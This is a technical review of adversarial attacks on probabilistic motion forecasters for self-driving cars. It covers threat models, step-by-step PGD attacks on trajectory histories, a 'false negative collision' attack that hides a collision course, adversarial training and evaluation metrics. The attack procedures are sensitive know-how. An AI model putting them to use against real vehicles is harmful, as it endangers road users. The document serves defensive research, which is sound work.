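# Defending probabilistic motion forecasters against adversarial attack

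## What is a probabilistic motion forecaster, and how is one attacked?

A motion forecaster is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that predicts where the vehicles and pedestrians around a self-driving car will be over the next few seconds. Its inputs are their recent positions, which the car's tracking software supplies, and often a map. Its output goes to the planner, which chooses the car's own path. A probabilistic forecaster outputs a distribution over future trajectories instead of a single trajectory. An adversarial attack on a forecaster makes a small, deliberate change to the recent positions to make the forecast as wrong as possible.

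A car nearing a junction may go straight on or turn right. Its history, X, is its positions so far, and its future, Y, is the positions that the forecaster must predict. Their lengths depend on the benchmark. Waymo, a self-driving company, runs the *Motion Prediction* challenge on its own driving data. The challenge supplies one second of history and requires predictions for the next eight seconds, for up to eight road users. Argoverse 2, another large driving dataset, has five seconds of history and six of future. In nuScenes, which the early attack studies used, a history lasts two seconds at two positions per second, so the forecaster gets only four points per car, or eight coordinates.

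Two distances measure how far a predicted trajectory ŷ lies from the true one y over T future steps:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance in metres between the predicted and true positions, averaged over all the steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. If the forecaster predicts that the car will go straight but it turns, and the two positions are 0, 3 and 9 metres apart over three steps, the ADE is 4 metres and the FDE is 9. When a forecaster outputs K trajectories, benchmarks usually score only the one closest to the true trajectory.

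### Why a single path fails

Suppose half of the cars with this history go straight and half turn right. A network trained to output the single trajectory with the smallest expected squared error, E‖Y − ŷ‖², will learn to predict the conditional mean, ŷ = E[Y|X]. If the cars that go straight end up 30 metres beyond the junction and those that turn end up 30 metres to the right of it, the mean is 15 metres ahead and 15 metres to the right. That point is on the pavement or inside a building, about 21 metres from either real outcome. In *Social GAN*, Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) criticised earlier pedestrian forecasters for this problem, because their distance-based loss taught them an "average behavior".

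The planner needs both futures and an estimate of how likely each one is. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that predicting many improbable futures can make a self-driving car brake abruptly in an ordinary situation.

### Where the randomness enters

The conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) produces alternatives with a latent variable Z, a random quantity inside the model whose value selects one of the possible futures. In the CVAE that Yuan, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *AgentFormer*, built for pedestrians and cars, Z stands for each road user's hidden intent, such as turning left or right. The distribution over futures is

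p(Y|X) = ∫ p(Y|X,Z) p(Z|X) dZ

A network maps the history X to the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over Z, which defines p(Z|X). A decoder takes the history and a draw from that Gaussian and outputs a trajectory, which gives p(Y|X,Z). The integral sums over every value of Z. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so in practice one draws Z several times and decodes each draw into a trajectory. At the junction, some draws decode to "straight" and others to "right".

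During training, a second network infers Z from both the history and the true future. The loss has two terms. The first is the squared distance between the true future and the trajectory that the decoder rebuilds from the inferred Z. The second is a KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between the distribution of Z inferred with the future and the one predicted from the history alone. This second term matters because only the history is available on the road. After this training, Yuan and colleagues trained a separate sampler that replaces plain draws of Z with K different linear transformations of Gaussian noise, so that the K trajectories spread out.

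A CVAE therefore uses the history twice, and an attacker can exploit both uses. Changing the history can shift the Gaussian so that draws that mean "right" become rarer, and it can also change the trajectory that a given Z decodes to.

A conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) has a simpler source of noise. In Social GAN, the generator takes a summary of the history and a vector z drawn from a standard normal distribution, and outputs a trajectory. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish generated trajectories from real ones, and the generator is trained to produce trajectories that pass as real. The noise has the same distribution whatever the history, so an attack can change only the trajectory generated from each z. Gupta and colleagues found that their generator's output at first depended little on z and was much the same path every time. They added a "variety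 loss", which draws k trajectories and applies the distance loss only to the one nearest the true path. With 20 samples at test time, this cut the average ADE on five pedestrian datasets from 0.67 to 0.58 metres over 4.8 seconds.

Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectron++*, made the latent variable discrete. It takes one of 25 values, each of which can come to stand for a kind of behaviour, and the integral becomes a sum:

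p(Y|X) = Σ_z p(Y|X,z) p(z|X)

For each value of z, the decoder outputs a Gaussian over acceleration and steering rate at every step. A simple vehicle model converts these into positions, so no predicted car slides sideways. Because z has only 25 possible values, the whole forecast is a mixture of 25 components, and a program can compute all of them instead of sampling z.

Diffusion models put randomness nearly everywhere. *Stochastic Trajectory Prediction via Motion Indeterminacy Diffusion* (2022) describes a forecaster, MID, that starts from a trajectory of pure Gaussian noise and cleans it up over many steps. At step s it computes

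yₛ₋₁ = (1/√αₛ) (yₛ − (βₛ/√(1−ᾱₛ)) ε(yₛ, s, X)) + √βₛ z

where ε is a network's estimate of the noise still in the trajectory, given the history, z is fresh Gaussian noise, and α, β and ᾱ are fixed constants that set the noise level. Every step except the last adds a new z. A gradient from the final trajectory back to the history has to pass through all of those steps.

A normalising flow generates a future by drawing one noise sample and passing it through an invertible function that depends on the history. The model can also invert the function to find the noise that would have produced any candidate future, and so compute that future's exact probability density. *FloMo* (Schöller and Knoll, 2021) does this in a single pass through the network. A CVAE gives only a bound on this density, and a GAN gives neither the density nor a bound.

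### Which models lead in 2026

Most of the top models on driving benchmarks output K trajectories at once, each with a score, rather than sampling them at random. Wu and colleagues describe this kind of output, formally a Gaussian mixture, as the de facto standard. Several well-known models produce 64 trajectories, then merge or discard them until five or six remain.

These models learn by a winner-take-all rule, closely related to the variety loss. For each example, training corrects only the predicted trajectory nearest to the true future. Wu and colleagues show that each predicted trajectory then settles at the mean of the futures for which it was the nearest. With K = 1, that mean is the useless diagonal across the corner. With a few more trajectories, "straight" and "right" each get their own. With 64, "straight" splits into many near-copies, whose probabilities become hard to interpret.

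*MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) compared its model with eleven others on the Argoverse 2 test set. The final error of the nearest of six predicted trajectories was 1.16 metres for DONUT, 1.17 for both DeMo and MoCAR, and 1.29 for QCNet, a leading model of 2023. DONUT and MoCAR are autoregressive, meaning they build each future piece by piece and update the surroundings as they go, but each of MoCAR's six futures still follows deterministically from the history. On the same dataset's multi-agent benchmark, *IMR* (2026) improved on the previous best model, QCNeXt, by 0.06 in a score that combines final error with probability. IMR also learns its set of futures by regression.

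Waymo is holding no formal contest this year, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. Parallel ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 interaction contest, which involves predicting the motion of several road users jointly. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which decodes all six joint futures in one pass. The paper reports a final error of 1.69 metres for Parallel ModeSeq, against 2.15 for *TrajFlow* (2025), a generative model that uses flow matching, a method related to both diffusion and normalising flows. TrajFlow also outputs several scored futures in a single pass, without repeated independent sampling. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary diffusion covers the possible futures well, but they consider its many steps too slow for use on board.

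All these rankings come from unaltered histories, so they don't measure robustness. They do affect how far research on attacks generalises. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first adversarial training method for probabilistic forecasters, which targets CVAEs and conditional GANs. Problems caused by sampling Z have no direct counterpart in models that don't sample, but problems caused by having several right answers also arise in those models.

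### What an attacker can change, and who the attacker is

An adversarial perturbation δ is an array of small displacements, one for each coordinate of the history. The forecaster receives X + δ in place of X. Cao and colleagues use the standard limit on its size,

S = {δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}

where ε is the budget and p selects the way of measuring. With p = ∞, no single coordinate may move by more than ε. With p = 2, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of all the squared displacements, so a large shift at one moment uses up the budget for the others. The choice makes a real difference: on a nuScenes history of eight coordinates, moving each one by the full ε gives a 2-norm of √8 ε, or about 2.8 times as much.

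The most direct way to cause such a perturbation is to drive a car along the perturbed path. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who computes such a path and drives it near the self-driving car. In our scene, the attacker intends to go straight but drifts and changes speed slightly on the approach, and the forecaster predicts a turn. Each position may deviate by at most 1 metre. Lanes in their data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7, so a car in the middle of its lane has about 1 metre to spare on either side. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset, so that the path is drivable.

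Forecasters model interactions between vehicles, so an odd history for the attacker's car can make the prediction for another vehicle wrong. Cao and colleagues illustrate their threat model with such a case, in which the self-driving car fails to predict a third vehicle's right turn, speeds up, and hits it.

An attacker could also tamper with the tracking software instead of the driving. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys several attacks on multi-object trackers. One of them, Tracker Hijacking, disturbs only a few camera frames but causes tracking failures that last much longer. The forecaster would then receive a history that no car drove. Such errors may well be larger than any ε the defender considered, and they need not obey the physics of driving, so the norm-bounded threat model only partly covers them.

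Some researchers care about these attacks even if no attacker exists. Cao and colleagues treat the attack as a proxy for the worst case among situations new to the model. On that view, the budget ε should reflect ordinary tracking noise and unusual driving as much as deliberate manipulation.

### Computing the perturbation

A white-box attacker has the model's full parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss, despite its name. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the update in a form that, for a forecaster, becomes

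δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇ L(X + δₜ, Y)) )

Step by step, the attacker does the following.

1. Pick a random starting δ inside the allowed set S.
2. Run the forecaster on X + δ and compute the loss L, for instance the ADE against the true future.
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to δ. For each coordinate, its sign tells which direction of movement raises the error.
4. Move every coordinate by a small step α in that direction.
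5. If δ has left S, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection Π.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the δ that gave the largest loss.

Zhang and colleagues adapt this to driving. Their limits on speed and acceleration make it hard to project δ onto the allowed set, so they instead multiply δ by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that satisfies every constraint. They run up to 100 rounds, and the resulting perturbations raise prediction error by about 150 percent. For the black-box case, they use particle swarm optimisation, which improves ten candidate perturbations by trial and error, using only the model's outputs.

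The attacker needs at least an estimate of Y, which lies in the future. The attacker decides where their own car goes next, so they mainly have to guess the other cars' movements. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack still works when these guesses are imperfect, because the attacker's own trajectory determines most of the effect.

PGD finds a perturbation that causes a large error, but not necessarily the worst one. The error it reaches is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a better search may still defeat a model that withstands PGD.

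### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. With θ for the model's parameters, the aim is

min_θ E₍X,Y₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ; X + δ, Y) ]

The inner maximisation finds a damaging δ for each training example, usually by PGD. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ so that the model predicts the true future from the perturbed history. Old perturbations become less effective as θ changes, so training must compute new ones at every step. A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to each update. Zhang and colleagues decided against the method because of this extra computation and because they expected it to generalise poorly from one attack goal to another. Cao and colleagues call it the most effective defence known for classifiers and set out to make it work for forecasters.

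The formula comes from image classification, where each picture has one correct label and the network gives the same answer every time. A probabilistic forecaster departs from that setting in several ways:

- With several futures in the forecast, the attacker has to decide whether to spoil the nearest one, the most probable one or the distribution as a whole.
- A car that drifts to the right may really be more likely to turn right, in which case a changed forecast is a correct response to the evidence.
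- The attack gradient depends on which Z the model happened to draw, so successive PGD steps can push in different directions.
- A noisy gradient of this kind can make an attack fail, and the model then looks more robust than it is.
- Training on damaged histories can teach a generative model to disregard the history and produce futures from Z alone.
- The usual certificates for classifiers guarantee that the top label will not change, and a distribution over trajectories has no top label.

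## What counts as an error when the forecast is a distribution?

A distribution over futures has no single error, so an attacker must choose a score to increase and a defender one to report. The same attack can raise one score tenfold and leave another unchanged.

In the earlier junction example, the car goes straight and the forecaster outputs two modes, each simplified here to a single trajectory. "Straight" ends 1 metre from the car's true final position, "right turn" ends 10 metres from it, and the two endpoints are 10 metres apart. Given the clean history, the forecaster assigns "straight" a probability of 0.8 and "right turn" 0.2. An attacker then perturbs the history so that these probabilities swap but the trajectories stay the same.

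### Best-of-K error

The usual benchmark score, the error of the predicted trajectory nearest to the truth, comes in two versions:

minADE_K = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₜ‖

minFDE_K = minₖ ‖ŷ_T⁽ᵏ⁾ − y_T‖

The case against scoring a single trajectory is that only one future happens, so the score would penalise the model for covering possibilities that did not occur. *FlowATC* (2026), which describes a forecaster for aircraft, points out that a plane on a given path may turn either way, carry on or enter a holding pattern.

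If the benchmark reads the two listed modes in the example, the minFDE is 1 metre before the attack and 1 metre after it. If the forecaster draws samples instead, the result depends on K. Let p be the probability of "straight". All K samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

E[minFDE_K] = 1 + 9(1 − p)ᴷ

Before the attack, the error is about 1.0 metre whether K, the number of samples drawn, is 5 or 20. After the same attack on the same model, it is about 3.9 metres for K = 5 but only 1.1 metres for K = 20. A defender could therefore make a forecaster look more robust just by drawing more samples.

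This problem also exists without an attacker. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review, warns that best-of-K scores become more biased as K grows, because a model that draws enough samples can reach a deceptively low error. A further difficulty under attack is that picking the nearest trajectory requires knowing the true future. The planner doesn't know it and has to act on the whole forecast, including the 0.8 probability now on the wrong turn.

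One remedy is to report several values of K, as *FlowATC* does with 1, 5 and 20. The review also describes a score that summarizes the whole curve of minADE against K. Another remedy is to include the probabilities in the score. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists several such scores, among them Brier-minFDE, the main metric on Argoverse 2. *LANet* (2025) defines it as minFDE plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the best trajectory. In the example, this score does change, rising from 1.04 to 1.64. But the penalty cannot exceed 1, so an attack that alters only the probabilities can add at most 1 to the score, however far apart the modes are.

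Other benchmark scores count hits instead of measuring distances. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted endpoint falls inside a window around the true one. Argoverse 2 uses a circle with a 2-metre radius, so the example is a hit both before and after the attack. Waymo's main metric, soft mAP, also uses confidence. It ranks all predictions in the dataset from most to least confident. The most confident prediction inside a window counts as correct, any others inside it are ignored, and those outside are false alarms. The swap would put a false alarm high in that ranking, so soft mAP would fall.

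Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) show in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* that a forecaster tuned for one of these two families of scores tends to do worse on the other. A model can lower its minFDE by placing several near-identical trajectories in the most likely mode, whereas soft mAP and the miss rate improve when the trajectories spread out. Their argument is about clean histories, but it also matters for robustness, because a forecaster that places all six trajectories in one mode has no alternative if an attack moves that mode.

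### Mean error and the most probable mode

A second option is to average the error over all the samples:

ADE = (1/KT) Σₖ Σₜ ‖ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₜ‖

The final-position version of this average goes from 2.8 to 8.2 metres in the example, and its expected value is the same for every K. It rises whenever probability shifts away from the truth. But forecasting the true probabilities doesn't get the best score. Suppose that 80 percent of cars with this history go straight and 20 percent turn, and that the forecaster knows both endpoints exactly. Forecasting 0.8 and 0.2 gives an expected error of 3.2 metres, while forecasting "straight" with certainty gives 2 metres. Adversarial training on this loss would therefore push a forecaster to drop its less likely modes.

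In their study of attacks by a nearby driver, Zhang and colleagues scored only the most probable trajectory of Trajectron++. In the example, this error goes from 1 to 10 metres. It depends entirely on which mode is most probable, so it can change abruptly. An attack that lowers the probability of "straight" from 0.8 to 0.51 doesn't change the error, but a further drop to 0.49 adds 9 metres.

They also measured the direction of the error, since an attacker who wants to fake a lane change needs the forecast to move sideways. For this they averaged the signed deviation to the left, right, front and rear:

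D = (1/T) Σₜ (ŷₜ − yₜ) · rₜ

where rₜ is a unit vector in the chosen direction. On average over their models and datasets, 62 percent of the attacks produced a deviation of more than half a lane, 1.85 metres. Smaller ones can matter too. In one of their cases a leftward deviation of 1.27 metres made a car in the next lane appear to be cutting in, and the self-driving car's planning rules called for braking at 12 m/s², harder than its software allows in normal driving.

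### Scores for the whole distribution

The negative log-likelihood, NLL = −log p(Y|X), measures how much probability density the forecast placed on the true trajectory. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists it among the standard metrics. NLL is a proper score, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Understating uncertainty therefore does not improve a forecaster's expected score.

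When the modes are well separated, the swap raises the NLL by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The rise would be the same if the wrong mode ended 50 metres away, because NLL doesn't depend on how far off the rest of the forecast is. NLL is also very sensitive to false confidence. If a forecast of a car's position along its lane is a normal distribution centred 1 metre from the truth, an attack that shrinks the standard deviation from 1 metre to 10 centimetres raises the NLL by about 47. The same attack reduces the mean error from 1.17 metres to 1.00.

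NLL doesn't suit every forecaster, since CVAEs and GANs can't compute the density exactly.

The energy score needs only samples, and it is also proper:

ES = E‖Ŷ − y‖ − ½ E‖Ŷ − Ŷ′‖

Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the mean error. The second lowers the score for forecasts that are more spread out, which removes the incentive to be overconfident. If 80 percent of cars go straight, a forecast that gives going straight an 80 percent chance scores 1.6 metres, while one that gives it 100 percent scores 2.0. In the example, the attack raises the energy score from 1.2 to 6.6 metres. The score also rises from 0.60 to 0.94 metres when the lane forecast shrinks. It therefore reflects both kinds of damage and is measured in metres, but it gives a mistake in an empty lane the same weight as one in the self-driving car's path.

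### Predicted collisions

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) object in *AdvDO* that a large ADE need not lead to concrete harm such as a collision, so they also report errors weighted by how strongly the planner's cost responds to each prediction. Their attack on the version of AgentFormer that uses a map raised its ADE by 85 percent, from 1.83 to 3.39 metres, but raised the weighted error by only 49 percent. They then connected planners to the attacked forecaster in 150 scenes. A rule-based planner collided 26 times when it committed to a six-second plan and 12 times when it replanned every half second. The harm from a given forecast error thus depends a good deal on the planner.

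A simpler measure is the share of sampled futures in which the other vehicle hits the self-driving car. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) define it as

CR = (1/K) Σₖ maxₜ c(ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, eₜ)

where eₜ is the self-driving car's position and c is 1 if the outlines of the two vehicles overlap and 0 otherwise. They attacked Trajectron++ on simulator recordings of drivers turning left across the path of an oncoming self-driving car, and drew 100 samples per forecast.

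One of their attacks moved the recorded positions to maximise ADE, producing histories that no real car could have driven. It raised ADE from 0.115 to 4.045 metres. But predicted collisions fell from 1.5 to 0.7 percent, so the scene looked safer by that measure, presumably because many of the forecasts were so far off that they also missed the oncoming car.

In another of their attacks, the "false negative collision" attack, the attacker picks a future path that hits the self-driving car and alters its own history so that the forecast stays close to what it was. In the version that a real car could drive, the largest shift in the history averaged 7 centimetres or less, and 72 percent of the altered paths ended in a collision. ADE hardly changed, at 0.123 metres under one limit on the perturbation and 0.105 under another. Their ADE formula compares the forecast with the attacker's original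 future, so a forecast that fails to follow the new path scores well. The predicted collision rate also stayed near 2 percent. To measure this attack's success, they had to check whether the attacker's actual path led to a collision.

### Comparing the forecast with itself

All the scores so far need the true future or the self-driving car's path. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, need neither. They work with series such as exchange rates and electricity use, not motion, and they define robustness by how far the forecast itself moves. Under their Definition 1, applied to an additive perturbation, a forecaster is ε–η robust at X if every δ that they consider with ‖δ‖ < η satisfies

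W₁(μₜ, μ′ₜ) < ε for every future step t

Here μₜ is the forecast distribution for step t from the clean history, and μ′ₜ is the one from the attacked history. W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance: the least total work, in probability times distance, that turns one distribution into the other. In the example, 0.6 of the probability has to move 10 metres, so W₁ is 6 metres. For a forecast of a single number it equals the average gap between the two sets of quantiles,

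W₁(μ, μ′) = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du

where F and G are the two cumulative distribution functions. Positions on a road have two coordinates, so there one has to solve the transport problem instead.

They chose this distance because a defender can't know which feature of the forecast an attacker will go after. If a quantity changes by at most 1 for each metre that the predicted position moves, then its expected value can't change by more than W₁. The distance to the true position is one such quantity, so at each step

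mean error after the attack ≤ mean error before it + W₁

In the example, the bound is 2.8 + 6 = 8.8 metres, and the actual value is 8.2 metres. A forecaster that is accurate on clean data and has a small ε therefore also has a small mean error under attack.

Both conditions are necessary. A forecaster that outputs the same distribution for every history has a W₁ of zero but is useless. The definition also penalises a forecast for changing even when the change is justified. The guarantee does not cover collisions, because a shift of a few centimetres can change whether two cars touch. The false negative attack would pass the test easily, since it aims to leave the forecast unchanged. The definition also treats each step separately, so a perturbation could change which early positions go with which late ones without altering any μₜ.

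The definition also applies when a new, possibly corrupted observation arrives. The old forecast, shifted by one step, should then agree with the new one. This would suit motion forecasting, where the model makes a new forecast several times a second.

### Attack objective, training loss and reported score

A robustness experiment involves three choices of loss, which often differ: the one the attacker maximises, the one training minimises, and the one reported in the results.

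In their work on adversarial training, Cao and colleagues measure error differently in the attack, the training loss and the reported results. Their attack maximises the squared error of a single trajectory, decoded from the predicted mean of Z. Their training loss for the CVAE adds a best-of-K term to the usual two terms. They report the error of the best of five samples. Their reported robust error may therefore be too low, even if PGD finds the worst perturbation for its own objective, because a different perturbation might increase the best-of-five error more.

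The swap example shows how badly this can mislead. An attacker who maximises the mean error would count the swap as a success, because it adds 5.4 metres. If the defender then reports the error of the best of 20 samples, the increase is 10 centimetres, and readers will wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

Matching the attack to the reported score helps, but a different objective can sometimes raise that score more. With drivable perturbations and limits on the future path, Schumann and colleagues found that ADE rose to 0.250 metres when the attack maximised ADE and to 0.581 metres when it maximised FDE. They suggest that the last step, where the displacement is usually largest, gives a stronger gradient than an average over all steps. It seems sensible to attack with several objectives and report the worst result for each score.

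A model trained for one metric can also score badly on another. DONUT, which learns by a winner-take-all loss close to minFDE, did extremely poorly on soft mAP when Knoche and colleagues applied it unchanged to Waymo's data. They propose training on NLL alone, then choosing the K output trajectories by a separate rule for each metric. Their version of DONUT reached the best results on all metrics of Waymo's motion benchmark this way. Anyone studying attacks on such a model would have to specify where they measure the damage, because the selection rule can hide it. A rule that picks the two best endpoints for minFDE would output both modes before and after the swap, so the score would not reflect the damage, whereas a rule that picks one endpoint would switch to the wrong mode.

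Two recent papers on randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of the history, also differ in what they score. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, use ADE both for the attack and for the results. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, observe that most robustness work scores the best of K, and they certify both the best prediction and the set of all predictions. They defend scoring only the best prediction on the grounds that many forecasters are designed to spread their samples in different directions, so requiring every sample to stay near the truth only works with a much looser safety threshold.

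| Work | What the attack maximises | Reported score and K |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, attacks by a nearby driver | ADE, FDE or deviation in one of four directions | The same six errors, for the most probable trajectory (K = 1) |
| Cao and colleagues, *AdvDO* | ADE | ADE, FDE, miss rate and off-road rate, plain and planner-weighted (K not stated) |
| Cao and colleagues, adversarial training | Squared error of the path decoded from the mean of Z | ADE, FDE, miss rate and off-road rate, best of K = 5 |
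| Yoon and colleagues, time series | Shift of the mean forecast towards a false target | Relative error of the point forecast |
| Schumann and colleagues, attacks on past and future | ADE, FDE or one of two collision objectives | ADE, FDE and predicted collision rate, averaged over K = 100, and actual collisions |
| Schumann and colleagues, smoothing | ADE | ADE of forecasts averaged over 20 noisy histories |
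| Zhang and colleagues, *TrajRS* | PGD, as a check on the certificates | ADE and FDE, best of K = 20, and certified radii |

Trajectron++ appears in five of these seven works, but its results couldn't be compared across them even if the datasets were the same. None of the seven reports NLL, the energy score or soft mAP. Yoon and colleagues define robustness for the whole distribution, but even their experiments measure only how the point forecast changes.

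### Attacks on spread and probabilities

The swap in the example attacks the mode probabilities. An attacker could also target the spread, making the forecast so vague that the car brakes for unlikely futures, or so narrow that the planner leaves no margin. No test of either attack on a motion forecaster appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The recent attacks target displacement or collisions, and Knoche and colleagues' recent criticism of benchmark scores concerns unaltered histories.

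The tools for such a test exist. In the time-series attack that Yoon and colleagues build on, the attacker picks a statistic χ of the forecast and a false target t, and looks for the perturbation that minimises

‖E[χ(Ŷ)] − t‖²

They let χ contain several quantities at once. An attacker could therefore include both the position and its square, then keep the first at its clean value and raise the second, which widens the spread without changing the mean. In their experiments, χ is only the forecast value at chosen steps.

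The objective is even simpler for mode probabilities. Trajectron++ computes an explicit probability for each of its 25 latent values, so an attacker could minimise p(z\*|X + δ) directly, where z\* is the value that best matches the true future. An attacker without access to gradients might adapt *DTP-Attack* (2026), a black-box method for trajectory forecasters that needs only a yes or no on whether the forecast meets the attacker's criterion. That criterion could be that "right turn" has become the more likely mode.

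The usual scores would hardly show an attack on a forecast's spread. Suppose the forecast of the final position along the lane is a normal distribution centred on the true position, and an attack widens its standard deviation from 1 to 3 metres. The most probable endpoint doesn't move, and the expected best-of-20 error rises only from about 6 to 18 centimetres, but the mean error rises from 0.8 to 2.4 metres.

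## When does an attack reveal a fault in the model?

When an attacker changes the history from X to X + δ by driving differently, the correct forecast also changes, from p(Y|X) to p(Y|X + δ). For example, a car that drifts to the right is more likely to turn right. Most attack studies still compare the new forecast with the future that followed the old history, so the error they measure includes both the model's mistakes about the new history and the real difference between the futures that the two histories lead to.

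That difference can be large. nuScenes gives two positions per second, so moving a car's latest position forward by 1 metre raises its apparent speed by 2 m/s. A forecaster that continues the last two positions in a straight line will then place the car 13 metres further ahead after six seconds. If the car had actually driven that way and kept its speed, the forecast would be right, but the test would still give a final error of 13 metres.

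Perturbing a driver's past trajectory can make the recorded future impossible. Schumann and colleagues (2025), who study attacks that alter both past and future, describe a driver who intends to turn left across the path of a self-driving car and wants the car to expect no turn. The perturbed approach may leave the driver unable to turn. The self-driving car then correctly predicts no turn and the deception has failed, but the attack still counts as a success if displacement error is measured against the recorded left turn.

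When an attack alters a vehicle's history, the forecaster's error is evidence of a fault only if a real vehicle could drive the altered history and the recorded future is still a plausible continuation of it.

### Perturbing the controls instead of the positions

In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues warn that a large change to the history makes it hard to tell a weakness of the model from a change in what the history means. Their attack adjusts the vehicle's acceleration a and the curvature κ of its path, then computes the positions with a standard vehicle model, the kinematic bicycle model:

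v′ = v + a Δt

θ′ = θ + v κ Δt

x′ = x + v cos θ Δt

y′ = y + v sin θ Δt

Here v is speed, θ is heading, (x, y) is position, Δt is the time step, and a prime marks the value one step later. If a and κ stay within a real vehicle's limits, the vehicle can drive the altered path.

Two positions per second are too few to estimate acceleration well. Cao and colleagues therefore first reconstruct a dense path, adjusting the controls until it fits the recorded points and stays within the limits. They then run 30 steps of PGD on the controls. The loss rewards forecast error and penalises closeness to other vehicles, extreme dynamics and deviations of more than about 1 metre from the original path.

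On 150 nuScenes scenes, AdvDO raised the ADE of Trajectron++ with a map from 1.88 to 3.20 metres and its FDE from 4.10 to 8.56 metres. The earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues, which moves positions directly, raised the ADE to 2.53 metres, but 12 percent of the histories it produced broke the curvature limit. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the attack's use of limits taken from dataset statistics. The highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. When they substituted realistic limits, the earlier attack raised the ADE to only 1.93 metres, barely above the error without an attack. AdvDO does much more damage under realistic limits, so the earlier attack's search must also have been weak.

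A second version of AdvDO deals more directly with the problem that an attack can change the correct answer. It fixes the car's current position, heading and speed and alters only the earlier path, so the car can reach the recorded future as easily as before. The ADE of Trajectron++ then rose by only 0.60 metres, to 2.48. For AgentFormer with a map it rose by 0.40 metres, about a quarter of the increase when the attack could also alter the current state. Cao and colleagues conclude that forecasts depend heavily on the current state. But the car's real future depends on it just as much, so some of the extra error under the stronger attack probably comes from models responding correctly to the altered state. The smaller increases, measured with the current state fixed, are better evidence of a fault.

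To check realism, five licensed drivers reviewed 50 trajectories altered by AdvDO and judged an average of 2.2 of them to break traffic rules. This supports the claim that people could plausibly drive these paths, but it doesn't establish that the recorded future is still the likely one. AdvDO's loss still measures error against that future.

The realism of the attack also affected adversarial training. Training AgentFormer on the earlier attack raised its ADE under that attack from 2.34 metres to 2.72. Training on AdvDO lowered its ADE under AdvDO from 3.39 metres to 2.54, but slightly raised its ADE under the earlier attack, to 2.42. Cao and colleagues suggest that the earlier attack was poor training material because its histories were unrealistic. Both kinds of training increased the miss rate on unaltered histories, from 28.2 percent to 37.8 percent with the earlier attack and 35.1 percent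 with AdvDO.

### Constraining the future as well

Schumann and colleagues take the controls from AdvDO and apply them to the whole drive. Their procedure is as follows.

1. Extract the acceleration and curvature at each step of the recorded past and future.
2. Add a perturbation to the past controls and another to the future controls.
3. Run the vehicle model forward to get one continuous altered drive.
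4. Give the forecaster only the altered past, and compute the attack loss.
5. Update both perturbations by PGD, and repeat for 100 rounds.

The perturbation may change acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre, and the car may never turn more tightly than a 5-metre radius.

The altered drive must also stay close to the recorded one. Since the perturbation acts on the controls, projection can't easily enforce a limit on positions. Schumann and colleagues add a barrier term to the loss instead, which the attack minimises:

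−ln(d_max − d)

where d is the distance from the recorded drive and d_max is 0.9 metres, small enough to keep the car in its lane. The term is about 0.1 when d is zero, 2.3 when d is 0.8 metres, and grows without bound as d approaches 0.9. If a step would cross the limit, the algorithm halves it until it doesn't.

In the version described here, d for the past is the distance between the car's altered and recorded positions at the same moment. For the future, d is the distance from the altered position to the nearest point on the recorded path, so the car may run early or late but can't leave its path sideways. The forecaster is never given the altered future. The altered future restricts the altered past, which must end in a state from which the car can still carry out its original manoeuvre.

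The simulator recordings contain 1,024 left turns by 16 drivers. The history and the future each last 1.2 seconds, at ten positions per second. The table gives the results for Trajectron++ with 100 samples per scene. Every attack maximised ADE.

| Attack | ADE (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Largest shift in the history, on average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.51 | none |
| Positions | 4.045 | 53.4 | 0.770 |
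| Positions, with limits from dataset statistics | 3.073 | 49.4 | 0.714 |
| Controls, future free | 1.030 | 1.66 | 0.841 |
| Controls, future constrained | 0.250 | 0.90 | 0.150 |

The position attack needs an average acceleration of more than five times gravity and turns with a radius of about 5 centimetres. Limits based on dataset statistics hardly helped. Schumann and colleagues explain that the simulator data include several collisions, whose extreme values loosened the limits.

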